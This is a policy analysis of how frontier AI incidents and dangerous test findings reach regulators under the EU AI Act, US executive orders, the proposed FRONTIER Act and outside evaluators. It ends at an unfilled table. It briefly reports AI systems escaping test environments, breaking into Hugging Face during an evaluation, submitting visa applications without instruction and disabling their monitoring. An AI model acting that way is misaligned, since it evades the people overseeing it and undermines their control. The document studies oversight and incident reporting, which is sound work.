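Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that a thief has copied the weights of its best model. It must report by 6 March. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks, so by 3 April and again by 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due 60 days later, on 9 July. The provider must keep its documentation for at least five years.

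Reports to the AI Office must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, corrective measures taken or recommended, and any relevant patterns found by monitoring the model after release. California requires only a short statement of what happened, and would not count the theft of model weights as an incident unless someone was hurt.

### What counts as a serious incident

The timetable is clear, but it is less clear which events start it. The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model shuts down a power grid for six hours and engineers then restore it, the provider could argue that the disruption was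 not irreversible. The provider might still have to report any resulting harm to patients or property, but on a slower timetable.

The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the act's definition omits. This is probably its most valuable addition, because a stolen model may do no visible damage for months. But whether a breach is "serious" is again a matter of judgement. A model that escapes its test environment, reaches the open internet and does nothing there might be a serious breach, a minor one or only a near miss, and the timetable doesn't cover near misses.

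A signatory must include a dangerous test result in the model report, with enough evidence to support the decision to release the model. As in California, such a result does not count as a serious incident.

### Developers that have not signed

Meta declined to sign the Code. Article 55 still binds it, so it has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that Meta compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences.

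A provider that has not signed the Code has not committed to sending a model report on release, so the AI Office may have to request its test results. The provider must report incidents "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. It could also argue that a theft of model weights that harmed nobody falls outside the act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission could reply that the Code shows what an adequate provider does, but it would have to establish this.

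According to the guidelines, non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. This gives companies a reason to sign. The office also has to do more work to learn the same things about a company that refused.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come mainly from four articles of the act. Under *Article 91* (European Commission online edition), it can ask a provider for its documentation or any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider "shall supply the information requested".

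*Article 92* (European Commission edition) lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member-state representatives, if a provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn which tests the officials ran.

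The Commission can hire independent experts for these evaluations. In judging their independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since few organisations have tested frontier models without a contract with a developer. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not ban them outright, which was probably unavoidable.

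Corrective measures come under *Article 93*, again in the European Commission's edition. The Commission can request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The drafting is odd. The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The second requires the Commission to evaluate the model first, even if the provider's own report already describes a serious danger. The third, the most drastic, requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Officials who read a report of serious danger might therefore find a clearer legal basis for a recall than for ordering better safeguards. In practice, they could start a "structured dialogue"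 and make any safety commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires a prima facie finding that the provider broke the act. A company that tested carefully and reported everything on time could have an extremely dangerous model without having broken the act, so the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

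### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently ignored a request for information, misled the Commission, refused access to a model, failed to carry out a requested measure or otherwise broke the rules. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

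A fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The same article notes that the EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% and its data protection law up to 4%. A California fine of $1 million is tiny by comparison. The €15 million figure matters for a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue, which SB 53 would not fine at all.

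Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A provider that discards its incident records after the five years required by the Code could therefore still be fined for the incident.

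### Who may see what the AI Office receives

Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the act to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests to be protected, including trade secrets, public and national security, and the integrity of legal proceedings. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

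There are several exceptions:

- Trade-secret protection gives way in the cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.
- Authorities may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings.
- Duties to provide information under national criminal law continue to apply.
- The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

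The warning exception matters for safety because it lets the AI Office alert hospitals or national security agencies to a danger without publishing the whole report. The last exception is narrower. If a model report described a serious biological risk, the Commission would need a suitable agreement before using this exception to share the details with an American regulator.

In formal proceedings, the accused provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's full file without redactions, but they may not share it with the provider. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. Anyone who voluntarily gives it documents for the proceedings accepts that the provider's side may get access under these rules, so an evaluator who submits evidence about a provider can't count on keeping it from the provider's lawyers. The Commission can also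 disclose information that a company calls confidential if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company a week to object.

Article 78 protects confidentiality but offers little safe harbour. The Commission can base a fine on a provider's own report. When it sets the amount, it must take account of commitments made under the Code, which may help a signatory that has behaved well, but Article 101 contains no discount for early disclosure. A provider whose finding also reveals a breach has some reason to keep its report vague, although a misleading report would add to its legal trouble.

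### How the Commission has used its powers

The first formal requests for information are dated 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company may lawfully ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, as opposed to models. Providers of models have to answer under Article 91, whatever the request is titled.

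The Commission's requests to AI developers followed several security incidents at AI companies, including the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had reported to the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. They also covered the access developers give outside evaluators, how developers handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission sent no request to some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with them.

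These are mostly questions about company practices. The answers could show that a developer gives outside testers too little access, but they do not have to include any particular test result. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they were among them.

A second set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Euractiv and Mondaq both connect that number with copyright, so probably fewer companies had to answer safety questions. The Commission had not announced that any company had broken the rules.

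If a company does not answer, the Commission sends another request and can then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. This gives an uncooperative company some extra time, which could matter a great deal if the model is already in use, though it matters little for copyright.

In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until they are ready, the Commission will depend heavily on outside experts or the provider's own infrastructure to use its power to evaluate a model.

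The AI Office has several ways to learn about a problem that a provider did not report. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority to send an alert and provide a secure interface for the evidence. Businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the office has a separate tool for whistleblowers.

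### Models that stay inside the company

The most serious gap concerns models that a developer never places on the EU market. The definition of a provider in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* covers someone who develops a model "and places it on the market". The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

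A company could train a model that is better at hacking than anything on sale, let 2,000 employees use it for AI research, and release only a weaker version in Europe. The company would still be a provider because of its other products. But it could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the stronger model, so it has no duty to notify the Commission about that model, write a model report or report incidents. The deadline for the model report depends on a market launch, which the stronger model would not have.

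That argument might fail. Writing code for a commercial product is not obviously "research, development or prototyping". One of the act's recitals exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties, so a developer could contest the point for years.

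The Code covers a little more of this period. A signatory's framework must consider the models it is developing or using, and the company must run lighter tests at set points during development. The AI Office can see the test schedule in advance, but it receives the results, in a model report, only if the model is released. California's rule is vague but better on this point, because developers must submit internal-use summaries whether or not they ever sell the model.

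### Nobody has to investigate

After a serious incident, the provider analyses the root cause itself. Under Article 92, the AI Office "may" evaluate the model, but neither the Act nor the Code requires an outside investigation. A qualified alert from the scientific panel does not oblige the office to act. The external evaluators required by the Code examine a new model's risks, which is different from finding out why a particular model broke out of a system in July.

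Letting the office choose its cases is reasonable because its limited staff could not investigate every report. But the provider has an interest in blaming a faulty setting instead of its training methods or management, and an official who reads only the provider's analysis may be unable to tell which was at fault. Requiring an independent inquiry into the most serious incidents, such as deaths or a model's escape from its developer's control, would add few cases.

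The office's powers are also better suited to examining models than companies. Articles 91 to 93 let it obtain documents, information and access to the model, but do not expressly let it interview engineers or enter an office. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can do both for certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. An inspection of a chatbot might therefore lead officials to the people who trained the model behind it. If a model had no product attached, officials would have to rely on written questions.

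## United States federal channels, from the 2023 order to the Super Intelligence Force

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the US president inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony, whereas the EU's AI Office has no express power to interview the engineers who train a model. For about a year, the federal government used the Act to make developers hand over their test results. President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. In autumn 2026 his administration began to demand prompt reports from developers, but no federal rule obliges them to comply.

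### The duty that lasted a year

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110* (2024), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report:

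- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the results had to include any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

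The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, whether or not the model had crossed a danger threshold or hurt anyone. A developer would have had to report test results on whether its model could break into a hospital's network, even if the model failed. Reports of failure are useful to officials because they show how quickly models are improving.

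The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began with a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In October the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had reported their red-team results, training plans and computing clusters. The department gave no details of the results, so outsiders can't judge how complete the reports were.

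A month before that statement, the bureau had proposed to make the survey permanent. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would require a company to notify the bureau every quarter of any large training run or computing cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The answers would be confidential under the Defense Production Act.

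*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, Institute for Law & AI, 2024) describes the rule's main strengths: the bureau could choose its own questions, demand clarification within seven days, and rely on civil and criminal penalties if a company refused. California's emergency office has no comparable right to follow up on a vague summary.

The proposed rule would have been slow, though, and it had no separate deadline for urgent findings. If a company got alarming test results in early January, it might not have filed its quarterly notice until April, and its answers could have arrived in May.

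Critics also doubted that the government could use the Defense Production Act in this way. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the act was an emergency law for military production. Bullock replies that Congress has widened the law's definition of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties have used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas in 2000 and 2001. He also points out that the developers did not object to mandatory reporting. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what information the government could collect and how it could use that information.

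Bullock's legal argument is fairly convincing, but the duty was politically weak because it depended on an executive order, which the next president could cancel without Congress. Trump did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The quarterly rule was still a proposal at the time.

### Testing agreements and promises to notify

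The remaining federal channels were voluntary. The main federal tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Commerce, by October 2024 the institute was testing models before release under agreements with two developers. Five developers now have testing agreements.

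Under these agreements, government staff run their own tests, which partly solves the problem that the developer sees nearly every finding first. But a developer that lets officials test a model has not necessarily promised to show them its own results. If the company's staff spent four months attacking a model and officials had two weeks, the company's results may well be more worrying.

Developers have also made promises in their own safety policies, such as the one quoted earlier to "aim to share relevant information" with government about a serious unmitigated risk. Bullock notes that critics have called such commitments vague, and that they let a company decide what to share and when.

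If a large developer put a firmer promise in its published framework, California could enforce it under SB 53, but no federal official has an equivalent power.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It works in several steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced hacking ability.
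2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protect the model during this time.
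4. The government and the developer choose the partners that get early access, for example to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accordingly describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight.

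This is a narrower channel for evaluation findings than the 2023 order. The benchmarks cover hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The review is also tied to a planned release, so a developer could use a covered model internally for months before the 30 days began. The newer order never requires developers to hand over their own test results.

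### Can anyone check a classified review?

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy objects that the White House intends to keep the whole framework secret, including the criteria for deciding which models it covers. She also cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. About 100 organisations had early access to models, and the government had not explained how it chose them.

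If the NSA cleared a model, outsiders could not tell whether its tests were any good. If the agency found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway, the public might not learn of it.

Security is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Publishing detailed benchmarks would show foreign intelligence services what American officials can detect, and might let a developer train its model to pass them. De Mooy agrees that some technical details should stay classified. She would follow the example of export control, where the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its own methods secret.

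She proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and promptly announce when a review leads to a restriction. This seems right, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing, for example, that officials reviewed nine models and delayed two. But the figures would not show whether the reviews were competent. Someone with a security clearance who works outside the reviewing agencies, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee staffer, would have to read the files to judge that. De Mooy mentions one bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident.

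"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. In the two months after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more than cooperating. Such pressure can secure access to a model, but it may make companies less candid, because a developer that fears a sudden shutdown has a reason to describe an ambiguous test result as reassuring.

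### Autumn 2026

After the summer's security incidents, the administration paid much more attention to reporting. In late September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its principles are voluntary (MeriTalk, 2026). A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a claim for deceiving consumers, but that falls well short of a duty to report test results.

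On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders soon warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it until February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

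Two days later Clayton said in a television interview that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting and that Clayton cited an episode in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted visa applications during testing. No federal law required the reports he wanted.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building the reporting system. Stan reports that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals. The inclusion of jailbreaks is promising because the federal system might accept a report that testers found a simple way around a model's safeguards. California does not treat such a finding as an incident.

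### The ten voluntary practices

On 16 October three federal bodies published ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI; the NSA; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices use the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI". A summary in the National Law Review gives two definitions that matter for reporting:

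- An "SI control incident" occurs when AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define their task or keep humans in charge.
- An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

Neither definition requires anyone to suffer harm, so both are broader than most of SB 53. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a copy of a hospital's network. If it leaves the copy and enters a real hospital's system, that is a control incident even if it does no damage. If it tries to leave and a firewall stops it, that is probably a near miss. The definitions may also cover some of the deception that California excludes, such as a model that disables its monitoring in a test of whether it would.

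But if the model breaks into the copy as instructed and stays there, the agencies don't count that as an incident. The word "uninstructed" excludes most findings about dangerous capabilities. It also excludes actions an attacker causes by hiding instructions in a web page or document, because the agencies treat the agent as having followed the attacker's instructions.

The practices set stricter evidence standards than any of the state laws. According to the National Law Review, a developer should preserve whatever evidence an investigation needs, including model weights, intermediate versions, network logs, reasoning traces and rejected actions. People should verify the key facts, with checks by models from a different family. Without this evidence, an official would have to rely on the developer's explanation of why an agent misbehaved.

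A developer should first make any reports that existing law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. It should then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The report should explain what the agent did without permission and why, not just which systems it damaged.

Lawsuits could give the practices some legal weight. The lawyers' summary predicts that courts and others will use them as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. It also advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is sensible for the company but could work against the practices, because a candid account of a near miss is most useful to CAISSI and is also what the company's lawyers would least like to share outside the company.

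### A request to limit liability

In November, federal agencies received a request to limit liability for 12 months. Of the federal steps in 2026, this came closest to a safe harbour. It addresses the fear of lawsuits, which is one of the main reasons to keep quiet about a finding.

A request does not change the law, however, so a state attorney general or an injured hospital could still sue even if an agency decided not to. The effect would also depend on whether an agency gave up a claim or only delayed it. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that reported an incident in January could still face a case after a 12-month pause.

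Officials met developers in December. Such a meeting can produce promises, but a duty to report would need a statute or a regulation based on one. Little of the federal system has that basis, as the table shows.

| Federal step | What it asks of developers | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Regular reports, including red-team results | Yes, under the Defense Production Act, until January 2025 |
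| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | Access to models for government tests | Developers choose whether to take part |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days' access to models with strong hacking skills | No. It binds only the agencies that had to design the system |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditing | No |
| Super Intelligence Force's warning, October 2026 | Prompt notice of incidents | No |
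| Ten practices, October 2026 | Preserved evidence, and reports of control incidents and near misses | No, but they point to existing duties that do |
| Liability request, November 2026 | Nothing. It was addressed to agencies | No |

The government still has ways to compel developers. De Mooy mentions that it could invoke the Defense Production Act again, which would probably be the quickest way to restore a duty to report test results. The administration would be using a power that Republicans criticised Biden for using.

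### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act would make reporting a statutory duty, which a new president could not cancel by order. The July 2026 text lists Representative Jay Obernolte as the member introducing it, and Representative Lori Trahan published it on her website. The list of critical safety incidents in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles California's, but stolen weights or loss of control would not have to cause death or injury to count. The bill would therefore cover the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service on the day it happened, though it still would not cover a dangerous result from a sealed test.

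The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, starting when it learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred. This starting point is clearer than California's "discovering". If people were at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Under Secretary could also make rules requiring reports to include other material, such as transcripts or an analysis of the cause.

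Large developers would send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. They would need the Under Secretary's agreement to follow another schedule, whereas in California the developer chooses one itself. As in California, most of the dangerous test results would reach the government through these summaries.

The bill gives officials better access through independent verification organisations, which the Under Secretary would license. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new capabilities undermined the verifier's earlier conclusion that the developer was managing its risks acceptably,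 the verifier would have seven days to send a further report. An evaluation finding could therefore start this deadline without any incident, provided that the verifier learned of the finding.

The bill would exempt the verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government documents. It limits access to incident reports and internal-use summaries within the department but does not exempt them from the Act. To withhold them, the department would have to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, and might have to defend that choice in court. State attorneys general could also ask to receive these reports, so people outside the department could see them.

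The bill's penalties are far heavier than those in California's SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also let the government fine smaller frontier developers for failing to report.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison. An alarming test result could be enough for an order even if the developer had broken no rule, whereas the European Commission needs evidence of a violation before it can take interim measures. This power would make reports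 more useful to officials, but without a safe harbour it would also give developers a stronger reason to withhold alarming ones.

The bill is not law. The July text would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting and the disclosure of test results. It is unclear whether "new" would cover duties that already exist, such as those in SB 53. The November revision reportedly replaced this ban with a federal minimum. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

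### OpenAI's proposal for tests without a veto

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same day as Trump's order. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). According to Khan, the plan would require the most capable models to have a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

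If CAISI found that a model could break into hospital networks unaided, the government would know before the public got the model under OpenAI's plan, which is an improvement on the current system. But the developer could still disagree and release the model the next day. Khan accepts that publicity and later liability may be enough for ordinary risks, but not for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. She also objects that the requirement would be weakest when the evaluators were most overloaded. If CAISI were too busy to finish its evaluation, it might never discover the danger, and the developer would automatically get permission to release the model. She suggests a limited extension instead.

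De Mooy wants the opposite default for the current review. She would allow release when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why, because officials could otherwise delay a model indefinitely. Her approach protects better against political abuse, but it works only if officials have a suitable power to invoke. The FRONTIER Act would provide one through its emergency orders. CAISI could then test the model without having the power to block it, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop the release if the result was bad enough.

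The incident section of OpenAI's plan has another gap. Khan quotes it as asking companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which might not cover a model that escaped during a test before deployment. OpenAI published this wording about six weeks before its own models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

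## Outside evaluators who find a danger

OpenAI's plan and the FRONTIER Act both depend on people outside a company testing its models. Outsiders already do this, but mostly because developers let them. When an outside tester finds a serious danger, usually no law requires a report to a public authority, and a contract may forbid one.

### Evaluators under contract

A contracted evaluator such as METR can see only what its agreement with the developer allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes options that range from minimal to experimental access. Evaluators with the most access would probably need more than 20 business days, because they would examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

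In return, the evaluator accepts limits on what it can say. Charnock and colleagues list terms a developer might want, including a non-disclosure agreement, a ban on taking copies offsite, and rules on who keeps or deletes the evaluator's notes.

So far, what happens after an outside evaluator finds a danger has depended heavily on the developer's goodwill. When METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refuses to fix a problem. When METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach, the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The evaluators could still tell readers how much the redactions mattered.

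Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised to host evaluators permanently and to narrow what the company can redact. Anthropic could remove material that is legally privileged, confidential to someone else, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

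Some agreements could be much more restrictive. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication of the findings, leaving the public with only the purpose and dates of the assessment. *Evaluation Cards* proposes that evaluators explain which legal or strategic constraints limited publication and how they addressed the risk of results going unreported. This would at least warn readers that something may be missing, if the evaluator is allowed to publish at all.

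### Independent researchers

Independent researchers are not sworn to secrecy, but they can normally test only what the company has already released. Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which careful testing often involves. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, researchers who test anyway risk lawsuits or the loss of their accounts.

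As a result, many researchers do not report what they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. If the developer thinks the finding is trivial, the researcher can publish it. Publishing puts pressure on the developer, but it may also show attackers how to exploit the problem before anyone has fixed it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

A state institute can have the same difficulty getting access as a private evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, but it has no statutory power to make a developer hand over a model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it asks companies for a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards off, access for further training, and the results of their own tests.

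The institute starts with automated tests and moves to more intensive ones if the results are worrying. The first round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. The second takes another one to two weeks. The third can include experts attacking the model or trials with human volunteers, and it can take several more weeks. A model that raised concerns at every stage could need well over a month of testing. If the developer planned to release it in three weeks, the institute would have to report its least certain results first and might finish the important tests too late.

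Developers get the findings before release so they have time to improve their safeguards. Inside the institute, only people on a named list can see the details of an exercise, and staff use code names for each company and each round of testing. The institute also wants developers to promise not to log its tests, which the European Commission can require.

Findings related to national security are harder to share. Suppose UK AISI used secret intelligence about a terrorist group to design a test, and a model gave the group's likely members useful help. The developer would need to know enough to fix the problem, but a full explanation could reveal what the intelligence services knew. The institute acknowledged that it was still working out how to disclose such findings.

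Some of the institute's work is public, including results for four large language models. The institute does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too immature, so a published report with no alarming results is not official approval.

If the developer disputes a finding, the institute cannot stop the release. But because the institute is a government body, it can warn ministers or other agencies. METR could find the same danger and have nobody in government whom its contract allows it to tell.

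### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure would give every evaluator a place to report dual-use capabilities, meaning dangerous capabilities that may also help defenders. It draws on interviews with 66 experts and borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers report software flaws privately so that companies can fix them before attackers learn of them.

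It would work as follows:

1. A "finder" discovers the capability. This could be the developer, a contracted evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. Congress would oblige developers to report, while other finders could do so voluntarily.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to a working group led by an agency that knows the field. CISA would lead on hacking and the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons. No existing agency is an obvious choice for models that act on their own, so the coordinator would handle those itself.
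4. The working group checks the finding and prepares defences with the developer's help.

If an evaluator found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, CISA would try to confirm the result. Agencies could then use the model to find the weak points in hospital systems and repair them before an attacker had a comparable model. If a model could design new pathogens, agencies could work with companies that make DNA to screen orders better.

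A confidential report gives defenders a head start only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get the model. Once a developer has published the model's weights, a report may still help, but defenders have much less time to use it.

The coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Even with 1,000 reports, each employee would receive little more than one a week, which seems manageable for an office that sorts reports and leaves most of the investigation to others.

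The reports would contain all relevant test results, planned safeguards and information about computing power. They would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which an agency rarely needs to prepare a defence and which a competitor would want to steal. Kolt and colleagues propose a looser limit, under which government would receive some information about training data.

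The proposal recommends that Congress include deadlines but does not set any itself. It mentions two examples from cybersecurity: 72 hours for companies that run critical infrastructure and one hour for federal agencies. Those deadlines start with an incident, but a capability finding often becomes clear gradually over weeks of testing, so a law would also have to specify how sure the evaluator must be before the time starts to run.

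A coordinator would not automatically settle arguments about severity either. The proposal recommends common categories, based on a cybersecurity system that classifies problems by whether officials should track them, attend to them or act on them. But it acknowledges that one person might use "high" for a capability expected to cause ten deaths, and another for one expected to cause a thousand. An evaluator and a developer could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to alert a minister immediately.

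### Which gaps have closed

The proposal identified several obstacles to reporting in 2024. Most of them remain at least partly in place.

| Obstacle in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
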